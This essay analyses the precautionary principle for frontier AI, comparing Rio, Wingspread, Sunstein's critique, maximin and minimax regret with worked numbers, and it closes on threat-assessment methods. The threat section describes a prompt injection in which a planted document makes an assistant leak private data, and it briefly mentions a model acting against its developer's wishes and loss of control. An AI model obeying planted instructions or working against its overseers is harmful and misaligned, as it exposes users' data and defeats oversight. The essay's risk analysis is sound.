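# Precaution and advanced AI risk: safety testing, formal threat assessment and their limits

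## What does precaution mean for frontier AI?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with possible serious harms that science has not yet confirmed. These rules share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify doing nothing. West German lawmakers used an early form of this idea in the 1970s, when they banned substances that they suspected, without conclusive evidence, of damaging the environment. Since the 1980s, governments have written the principle into international agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals, biodiversity and the climate.

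People now invoke the principle in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions in biology or operating a computer, whereas a narrow AI system does one job. Governments and developers have to decide whether to restrict these models even though the worst effects people fear from them, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems, have not occurred and may never occur.

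### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, defines a hazard as anything that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A vial of smallpox virus in a locked freezer is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on how likely someone is to get it out and how many people would then die. Marginal risk is the extra risk a new AI model creates beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as a search engine or an older model.

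"Catastrophic risk" has no agreed meaning. People who work on AI policy usually apply it to mass deaths or to damage that a society could not repair, and some lawmakers have set thresholds based on the number of deaths or the amount of monetary damage.

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* limits the term to situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability, as in roulette. It uses "uncertainty" for situations in which they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities, and "ignorance" for those in which they cannot list the outcomes.

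AI presents cases of what decision theorists call risk, uncertainty and ignorance. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. This is a case of risk, because a hospital can plan around a measured rate, at least for questions similar to those in the study. A model that might help someone make a pathogen is a case of uncertainty, because the bad outcome is easy to describe but nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen. Loss of control is closer to ignorance, because specialists disagree about which abilities would let an AI system prevent people from regaining control of it. Most of what policy documents call catastrophic AI risk is therefore uncertainty or ignorance in the decision theorist's sense.

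### The Rio and Wingspread formulations

Supporters of precaution often cite asbestos. For years regulators discounted the danger because nobody had proved that the fibers caused lung disease. By the time researchers established the link, it was too late for many of the people exposed. Two texts from the 1990s set out different ways to prevent a repeat.

The earlier one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for delay, so a government can still comply if it postpones action for a different reason, for instance that the measure would cost more than it is worth.

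Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists drafted the later text at a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, gives the full wording in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). According to the statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

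Wingspread therefore calls for action, while Rio only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay it. Wingspread's core rule doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. The participants also addressed corporations and individuals as well as states, and they wanted an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including not going ahead. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what injured them.

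Philosophers and lawyers call rules like Rio's weak and rules like Wingspread's strong. The philosopher of science Steel explains the usual distinction in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat, while the strong version requires precaution against any serious and scientifically plausible hazard. Critics call the weak version trivial, and they call the strong one self-defeating because regulations can also do harm.

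Neither text was written with AI in mind. Rio's covers the environment, so applying it to a chatbot requires an analogy. Wingspread's covers human health, so it applies directly to a man-made epidemic. Kyler (2026), who directs an environmental organization on the coast of Georgia, argues in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* that AI policy should adopt every part of the Wingspread text, including the shifted burden of proof.

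Shifting the burden of proof to developers would matter more for AI than for most products. Officials who want to restrict a model still have to justify doing so under a weak rule, whereas Wingspread's rule requires the developer to justify going ahead, and missing evidence counts against release. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often cannot meaningfully explain a general-purpose model's behavior, predict its specific failures or demonstrate that those failures will not happen. If a regulator demanded literal proof of harmlessness, no current developer could supply it, and the rule would work as a ban. Anyone who proposes this shift for frontier AI therefore also has to say how much proof is enough.

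### The three parts of a precautionary rule

Several scholars whom Steel discusses, including Neil Manson and Per Sandin, have found the same three-part structure in the many formulations of the precautionary principle. The harm condition sets how bad the possible outcome must be. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be that it could happen. The remedy is the action to take once both conditions hold.

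One example is a model that might help a novice, someone with no laboratory training, make a dangerous pathogen. This case easily meets the harm condition, even under Rio's stricter test of severity, because an epidemic could kill people far from where it began and those deaths would be irreversible.

People disagree about the knowledge condition. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also cite a trial in which people using models without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials found no effect or a small, mostly statistically insignificant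 one, but they used few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested were soon outdated. Even with a model's help, a would-be attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Researchers cannot simply settle the question with a realistic experiment, because it might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

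Someone who requires proof that novices can complete the real task would conclude that the condition has not been met. The ethicist David Resnik, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, sets a much lower standard. He requires only that a threat be plausible, meaning that scientific arguments such as precedent or analogy support it, and he allows that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. The pathogen case easily meets this standard.

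In 2025 several developers took precautions without conclusive evidence that their models were dangerous. Anthropic's tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and called this a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". The extra measures included filters that block requests and answers about weapons development.

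| Part of the rule | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Developers on biological misuse, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Severe harm from biological weapons |
| Knowledge condition | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links still unproven | Tests cannot exclude meaningful help to novices |
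| Remedy | No postponing cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent | Release with additional safeguards |

The developers' rule has a knowledge condition that resembles Wingspread's, since doubt about the model's safety is enough to trigger a response. But its remedy is mild, since the model still goes on sale. A rule can be strict about evidence and lenient about consequences, or the reverse. Calling a rule "weak" or "strong" obscures this because it treats strictness as one quantity.

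### From disclosure to a ban

Remedies for frontier AI range from paperwork to prohibition. Disclosure is the least burdensome for developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, includes a duty on companies to give relevant information about their systems to regulators, users and other firms that build on the models. Under a disclosure duty, the company still decides whether to release a system, but officials and customers learn more about it.

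Required testing adds work and delay, but it does not by itself prevent a release, because a company could get an alarming result and release the model anyway. A law that makes safeguards a condition of release would block models that lack them, such as a model without working filters. Developers adopted safeguards of this kind voluntarily in 2025, and such a law would make them mandatory.

Limiting access goes further, because it prevents most people from using the system. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, a tool that designs proteins, to selected researchers. Such a limit works only while the developer keeps the model's trained parameters private. Once the developer publishes them, making it an open-weight model, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release.

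A pause in training applies earlier, before the dangerous ability exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving toward this in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment or a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need advance approval, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Officials could then pause training by withholding approval.

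A ban forbids a whole class of systems indefinitely. Environmental policy has a precedent in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, activities likely to endanger nature should not proceed until their potential harm is fully understood. Steel stresses, however, that a ban is only one response open to supporters of the precautionary principle. According to much of the legal literature, the response should be proportional to the size of the danger.

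The ranking is rough, because a two-week pause may cost a company less than a permanent limit on its customers, and one law can combine several steps. Still, it shows that a person's support for precaution tells us little about which of these steps they favor.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that includes internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) welcomes these precautions as a useful start and favors "prudence", meaning confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability, more money for testing and better cyber defenses. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams) treats the same agreement as close to no regulation at all and calls for licensing, independent tests before deployment and legal power to halt a dangerous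 activity. The argument for these stronger measures rests on the harm condition, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on a company being able to pay for damage afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe.

One person can also support measures at several points on the scale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken in favor of mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government powers to intervene, according to Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*. He has also called for a global slowdown in AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. A slowdown is a weaker measure than a pause but much stronger than a testing rule. These are all opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of how people use the word "precaution" than of how large the danger is.

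### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

Officials must decide when to apply a remedy as well as which one to use. The timing is difficult because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If officials act too early, they may introduce ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

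Research itself causes part of the delay in evidence. The early uplift trials soon became dated because newer models replaced the ones they had tested, and the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, draws on work published before December 2025. Companies add to the delay because they have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Researchers have solid evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, but they rely on modeling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy. Rio's principle partly answers their dilemma between acting too soon and waiting too long. It guards against waiting, but its only safeguard against acting too soon is the term "cost-effective". Whether restrictions should wait for better evidence remains in dispute.

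The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and it means that officials who wait for perfect evidence may lose much of their power to act. The draft prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering suggests how this could happen with AI. According to Common Dreams, the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Commitments of that size give a firm a strong reason to resist any later pause.

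Collingridge recommended disciplined trial and error rather than having governments demand proof of safety in advance. He wanted technologies developed in small steps, with flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that mistakes would be found early and do little harm. That advice is easy to follow for much of what AI models do, such as drafting letters or finding bugs in software. It is much harder to follow for the pathogen case, where the first mistake could be an epidemic, and for open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw once a mistake is found.

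## Does the precautionary principle give usable advice?

A decision rule selects one of a person's options based on what that person knows about each option's consequences. An official who must choose between allowing, restricting and banning a model's release needs such a rule. Rio's weak rule gives too little guidance to make that choice, and critics have mostly attacked strong versions like Wingspread's. Their main complaint is that a strong rule forbids every option.

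### Risks on every side

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation carries risks too. His objection is that it gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. For example, genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, so the principle forbids planting them. But a ban might deprive badly fed people of cheap nutrition, so the principle forbids the ban as well. A partial ban carries some of both risks. Sunstein returned to this criticism in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*.

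Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applies the argument to AI. It says rules slowing AI development would mean forgoing benefits such as faster vaccine development and better models of how proteins fold, and concludes that the principle offers little help. Delaying a vaccine threatens human health, and Wingspread's wording covers such threats.

If the principle gives no guidance, its popularity needs explaining. Sunstein attributes it to five habits of mind. People feel losses more sharply than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they overlook the wider effects of a regulation. Each habit keeps people from noticing some of the risks, so the principle seems to favor one course of action.

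This explains why people like the principle, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution is a mistake. The habits also don't always push toward caution, since a catastrophe that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind. Sunstein himself notes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay acting without good reason when the costs fall now and the benefits come much later.

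The objection works only when restricting and not restricting both risk harms that meet the rule's conditions. Wingspread's conditions are so easy to meet that this happens nearly every time. A rule that required graver harm or better evidence would run into the problem less often, and most attempts to repair the principle add one of these requirements.

### Maximin for catastrophes

Sunstein still sees a role for precaution. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, he rebuilds the principle in three parts, for catastrophes, for irreversible harms and for lesser risks that call for a margin of safety. He proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He suggests that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least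 bad.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006). Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B, but someone who knew that A would pay out 99.99999% of the time might reasonably choose A. Maximin is therefore appealing largely because the probabilities are unknown.

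Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, care little for the gains that the safe option gives up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that everyone who works on the principle agrees on this last condition, even when they disagree about the rest.

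The condition about gains is the most problematic. Gardiner thinks climate policy meets it, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein replies that rapid cuts would probably raise energy prices and, with them, unemployment and poverty, so nobody can claim to care "very little" about these effects. He likewise argues that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

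His reply is strong against sweeping measures, such as an indefinite halt to all frontier development, but much weaker against narrow ones. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to enhance a pathogen barely affects most users. Such a filter can meet Gardiner's conditions even when the halt does not, although both are meant to prevent the same epidemic.

These conditions make the advice obvious, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. Steel lists Gardiner's conditions somewhat differently from Sunstein and includes a requirement that the precaution guarantee that we avoid the catastrophe. He argues that with that guarantee and a minimal cost, many rival decision rules give the same answer as maximin, so the easy case doesn't show which of them to follow when costs rise or the guarantee disappears. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that precaution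 has any central rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank as weaker or stronger.

Economists object that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the chooser can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He is more worried that maximin could use up a society's budget. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and a thousand very bad hazards with probabilities as high as 90%. If it spent heavily on the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

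He concludes that regulators should roughly compare how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes with what they would lose by guarding against it. They can often estimate both without probabilities. He accepts strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

### Consistency and proportionality

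Steel wants to keep a broader principle than Gardiner's, so he has to answer Sunstein's objection directly. He considers several replies from other scholars and finds them inadequate. One is to require a minimum standard of evidence, but a precaution's side effects may meet that standard too. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics would then consider the infection and ignore the resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible harm.

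Steel objects to a more tempting reply, which is that people have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to prevent it, so a developer who releases a dangerous model acts worse than a government that holds back a useful one. Steel argues that regulating is also an act, so a stronger duty to avoid causing harm would count against the regulator as well.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Steel uses "version" to mean a particular choice of harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

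Whether the precautionary principle supports the pathogen filter depends on how much evidence of harm it requires. If it requires precaution against any irreversible harm that someone can imagine, it both supports the filter and rules it out, because someone can imagine the filter blocking the scientist who would have stopped the next epidemic. If it requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, the virology results that Bengio and colleagues report might be enough to justify the filter. It would then rule the filter out only if there were comparable evidence that filters cause irreversible harm.

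The test is harder for large measures to pass. Steel mentions preemptive war, which the principle could not justify if no version of the principle recommended it consistently. Someone who supports a pause in AI training because of expert opinion must also accept equally good expert opinion that a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead.

Consistency removes the contradiction that Sunstein complained about, but the principle then often gives no advice. When the model and the restriction both threaten a catastrophe, and the evidence for each threat is equally good, no version of the principle can recommend the restriction. Officials then need a way to compare the two threats, and Steel's two requirements don't provide one.

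### Ruin and recoverable loss

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that critics such as Sunstein have mixed up two kinds of harm. A gambler who loses a bet can play again, but one who loses his entire fortune cannot. They call the second loss ruin, which for a species means extinction. They would apply a strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, only where harm can spread through a whole system and end in ruin. Elsewhere they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

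This gives them an answer to the common complaint that a cautious person could never cross the road. A pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't spread to other pedestrians, and may teach them to be careful. For the same reason, they leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

Their case rests partly on repeated exposure. If each exposure to a danger carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the probability of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures and 63% after 10,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is tiny has the same reason to accept it the next time. A long series of model releases could build up danger in this way even if each release looked reasonable by itself.

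The result depends on the risk per release not shrinking. If the first release carried a risk of one in 10,000 and each later release carried half the risk of the one before it, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000. A developer could avoid the result by learning enough from each release, so the argument depends on how much developers learn.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm, because the loss extends over all future time. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this calculation gives the same result for a large risk of ruin as for a small one. A measure that cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% would be enormously valuable, yet the expected loss would be infinite before and after, so the calculation would show no improvement. If the measure carried its own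 tiny chance of extinction, the calculation could not be used to compare the two dangers.

In practice they avoid some of these problems by treating certain risks as zero. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they dismiss the idea that scratching one's nose could end it. But that is a judgment about probability, and a new technology has no such record to support one. The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) calls the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and biologically naive. Sunstein observes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look like badly outdated examples of dangers that called for maximin, which is a reason for care before applying it to the next candidate.

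Another of their arguments does not rely on infinities. If expected benefits stay the same, greater uncertainty spreads the possible outcomes more widely in both directions and makes ruin more likely. People often cite distrust of scientific forecasts as a reason to carry on as before, but someone who thinks that forecasts about AI are worthless therefore has a reason for more caution, provided that ruin is among the possible outcomes.

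For AI, much depends on how strictly one defines "ruin". Human extinction plainly qualifies. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people is a less clear case, because it would spread through a connected world in the way that worries Taleb and colleagues, but humanity would recover. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because the risk of extinction is not zero and the harm would be irreversible, even though scientists disagree about the probability. If they are right, governments must regulate AI, but officials still have to decide how strictly, and the restrictions they consider may have non-zero risks too.

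Taleb and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to prevent ruin can create new risks to the whole system, and they prefer to remove the source of a threat. By that standard, halting a dangerous training run is a better precaution than building a powerful AI system to police other AI systems.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More wanted to replace the precautionary principle altogether. Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, which he worked on in 2005, starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under his alternative, officials would count the opportunities that a restriction closes off as well as its direct costs, and would favor measures proportionate to the probability and size of the effects.

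Econlib (2007) describes two further parts of More's principle as the best. Under "triage", known and proven threats take precedence over hypothetical ones. Under "symmetrical treatment", officials treat technological risks the same way as natural ones, so a death from a natural virus counts as much as one from an engineered virus.

Proportionality and triage don't fit together perfectly in More's principle. Responding in proportion to a risk's probability and magnitude is close to the expected-value reasoning economists use, in which an improbable catastrophe can matter a great deal. Triage gives the same catastrophe the lowest priority until somebody proves the threat. A person worried about AI could accept most of More's principle and reject only triage.

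Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compare the precautionary principle with Max More's proactionary principle by how much people must know before they act. Supporters of the proactionary principle would go ahead and fix problems along the way, while supporters of precaution would resolve them beforehand. Holbrook and Briggle add that people tend to choose between the principles according to their interests, because a company may collect the gains from acting early without bearing the full cost of the damage. An interviewee in Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* would make More's principle the general rule and precaution an exception that its supporters have to justify case by case.

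### A worked example

Suppose a model has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 units. The units can be money, lives or anything else, as long as every loss is measured in the same unit. A proposed restriction would cause a loss of 20 units and reduce the probability of catastrophe by a quarter, to 0.75*p*. The expected loss is 10,000*p* without the restriction and 20 + 7,500*p* with it. The restriction therefore reduces the expected loss when 2,500*p* exceeds 20, or when *p* is above 0.8%.

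An official who trusts an estimate of 2% should therefore restrict, because the restriction saves 50 units in expectation and gives up 20. An official who trusts an estimate of 0.1% should not, because the restriction would save only 2.5. Many economists hold that a decision-maker always has some estimate, because her choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs still face real uncertainty.

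Suppose, then, that the official knows only that *p* lies between 0.01% and 10%, a range that a threat assessment might produce. For cases like this, Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis, in which the official checks whether the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. If the range were 1% to 10%, she would restrict. But the 0.8% threshold lies inside her range, so the check doesn't settle whether to restrict. Taking the midpoint doesn't settle it either, because the midpoint depends on the scale she uses. It is about 5% if she measures in percentage points, which favors restricting, and about 0.3% if she counts in powers of ten, which doesn't.

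Minimax regret is a rule for such cases. An option's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss from the option that would be best if the official knew *p*. If *p* is 10%, the loss is 1,000 without restriction and 770 with it, so the regret of not restricting is 230. If *p* is 0.01%, the loss is 1 without restriction and 20.75 with it, so the regret of restricting is 19.75. These are the largest regrets for each option, and minimax regret picks the option with the smaller one, so the official restricts.

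Maximin gives two answers, depending on what "worst" means. If the decision-maker compares the worst outcomes, the largest possible loss is 10,000 units without the restriction and 10,020 with it, because the catastrophe remains possible and the restriction itself adds 20. Maximin over outcomes therefore rejects the restriction, and would do so even if it added only one unit of loss and removed 99% of the risk. Anyone who treats maximin as the mathematical form of precaution has to explain this result. It also shows why Steel's list of Gardiner's conditions includes a guarantee that the precaution works.

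The official can instead assume the worst probability in her range, which is 10%, and compare expected losses. The expected loss is then 770 if she restricts and 1,000 if she doesn't, so maximin over probabilities favors restricting. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes the two kinds of caution behind these answers. One is pessimism about probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely, and the other is giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Maximin over outcomes is the extreme form of the second, since it gives the worst outcome all the weight.

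Both minimax regret and maximin over probabilities depend heavily on the highest probability in the range. If that probability is lowered from 10% to 1%, the two rules no longer agree. Maximin over probabilities still favors restricting, which has an expected loss of 95, against 100 for not restricting. Minimax regret now favors not restricting, which has a largest regret of only 5, against 19.75 for restricting. A dispute about which rule is properly cautious can therefore turn out to be about that one probability, which is often poorly supported.

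Who bears the burden of proof also decides the outcome, even when the evidence is the same. If the developer has to show that *p* is below 0.8%, the developer fails and the restriction goes ahead. If the official instead has to show that *p* is above 0.8%, as More would require, the release goes ahead because the official fails too.

### When the restriction has its own catastrophic risk

Suppose the restriction could itself cause a catastrophe, for example by holding back defenses against an epidemic. Let *q* be the probability of this separate 10,000-unit loss. The expected loss from restricting becomes 20 + 7,500*p* + 10,000*q*, so the restriction is worthwhile when *p*/4 is greater than *q* + 0.2%. If *p* is 2%, for instance, *q* has to be below 0.3%.

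The table shows the advice each rule gives while *p* still ranges from 0.01% to 10%.

| Rule | No catastrophic risk from restricting | *q* from 0.01% to 1% | *q* from 0.01% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precautionary principle | Restrict | Forbids both options | Forbids both options |
| Steel's consistency requirement | Restriction passes | Depends on the evidence for each threat | Depends on the evidence for each threat |
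| Expected value with an infinite loss | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Expected value | Restrict if *p* is above 0.8% | Needs estimates of *p* and *q* | Needs estimates of *p* and *q* |
| Maximin over outcomes | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
| Maximin over probabilities | Restrict (770 against 1,000) | Restrict (870 against 1,000) | Don't restrict (1,770 against 1,000) |
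| Minimax regret | Restrict (19.75 against 230) | Restrict (119.75 against 229) | Don't restrict (1,019.75 against 229) |

Sunstein's objection thus defeats the strong principle but not several numerical rules. Minimax regret and maximin over probabilities still give advice, which depends on what officials know about the restriction's dangers. When the restriction's own risk is at most 1%, both rules still favor restricting.

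When *q* has the same range as *p*, both rules favor not restricting the model. This holds even if the restriction would remove the original danger completely, because the two catastrophes would then balance and the restriction's 20-unit cost would be the only remaining difference. Equal ignorance about both sides therefore favors the option without that cost. Uncertainty about the model isn't enough to justify a restriction, so supporters also need reasons to think that the restriction's own worst case is less likely. Opponents need more than an account of how it might backfire.

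### The value of waiting

The official can often decide later, when she knows more, though the discussion so far has assumed that she must decide once and for all. An irreversible choice takes away the chance to decide later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as investors pay a small sum now for the right to make a larger purchase in the future.

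The worked example shows what such an option could be worth. Suppose the restriction carries no catastrophic risk of its own, and the official thinks there is a 95% chance that *p* is 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is 10%. A year of research will reveal which. On average, *p* is about 0.51%, which is below the 0.8% threshold, so a permanent restriction today has a higher expected loss (58.2 units) than never restricting (51.0 units).

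If she waits for the research and restricts only when *p* turns out to be 10%, her expected loss falls to 39.5, provided no catastrophe happens in the meantime. The chance to learn before deciding is worth about 11.5 units. This is a case for delaying the regulation. According to Sunstein, the United States guidance for regulators that was in effect until 2023 suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay also has costs.

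The case assumes that the restriction will still work in a year. It may if the model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it. If the developer publishes an open-weight model during that year, a later restriction may achieve nothing, and the official's expected loss returns to 51.0. She should then be willing to accept up to 11.5 units of added loss from a temporary hold on the release. A hold that adds 5 units brings her expected loss to 44.5, which is lower than with either a permanent restriction or no restriction.

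The value of waiting can therefore be a reason to delay both a release and a regulation. It favors delaying any step that is hard to undo, as both an open-weight release and a permanent licensing system may be. A hold that expires on a fixed date is easier to reverse, at least on paper. If officials keep renewing it until it amounts to a permanent restriction, the expected loss rises to 58.2, the worst result, so the expiry date has to be credible.

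Irreversibility alone isn't enough to decide which step to delay. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If a patient dies while a useful model is on hold, that death is irreversible too. Such deaths count among the losses from the hold, and they can easily push the total above 11.5 units. The hold also has to produce useful information. If no result from the year's research could move the official's estimate across the 0.8% threshold, the option to wait has no value and she might as well decide today.

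## How is a formal threat assessment built?

Officials who must decide whether to restrict a model need a range for *p*, the probability of catastrophe, and the highest value in that range often determines their decision. A formal threat assessment is one way to produce this range. Analysts first write a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and against what target. They then estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow.

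*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Analysts list possible harms during identification and estimate their likelihood and consequences during analysis. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier models, because what these models can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the other systems they work with. Analysts have therefore borrowed methods from nuclear power, aviation and computer security.

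### Threats to a system and threats from it

"Threat modeling" has two senses. Security engineers usually mean a study of threats to a system. Carmakers, for example, list the ways someone could attack a vehicle's electronics and assign each a likelihood. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable attack on an AI assistant. Someone plants a document containing a hidden instruction in the collection that the assistant searches. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instruction and sends private data to an outsider.

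In AI policy, the term more often means a study of the threats a system poses to other people. Criminals might use a model to break into a hospital's network, or a model might act against its developer's wishes. Threats to a system and threats from it can overlap. The assistant with the planted document is both the target of the attack and the means by which private data leaks. Thieves who copied a model's parameters could remove its safeguards and use it against others, so an assessment of the threat to the public also depends on how well the developer protects the parameters.

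### Fault trees and event trees

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from a harm and works backward to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and calculates the chance that at least one happens.

Suppose attackers can enter a network by deceiving an employee, which works with probability 0.3, or through outdated software, which works with probability 0.2. If they can try both and the two routes are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44. If they must also disable the backups, which works with probability 0.5, the chance of success falls to 0.22.

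Sometimes attackers can try only one of two routes, because the attempt would expose them. If they are equally likely to pick either, their chance of getting in is 0.25, compared with 0.44 if they could try both. The analyst's assumptions about how attackers behave can therefore matter as much as the probabilities.

An event tree starts from a trigger and splits at each later event into success and failure. For example, a group of companies might face 200 attempted attacks a year. Attackers break in on half of the attempts, spread through the network in a fifth of those cases, and disrupt operations in a tenth of the cases where they spread. That means 100 attempts fail at entry, 80 at spreading and 18 at disruption, which leaves 2 successes.

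*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuclear and aviation engineers combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree shows what could follow if a pump breaks, for example, and a fault tree shows how the backup pump might also fail. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to similarly break each path from a model's abilities to a real harm into separate, measurable steps.

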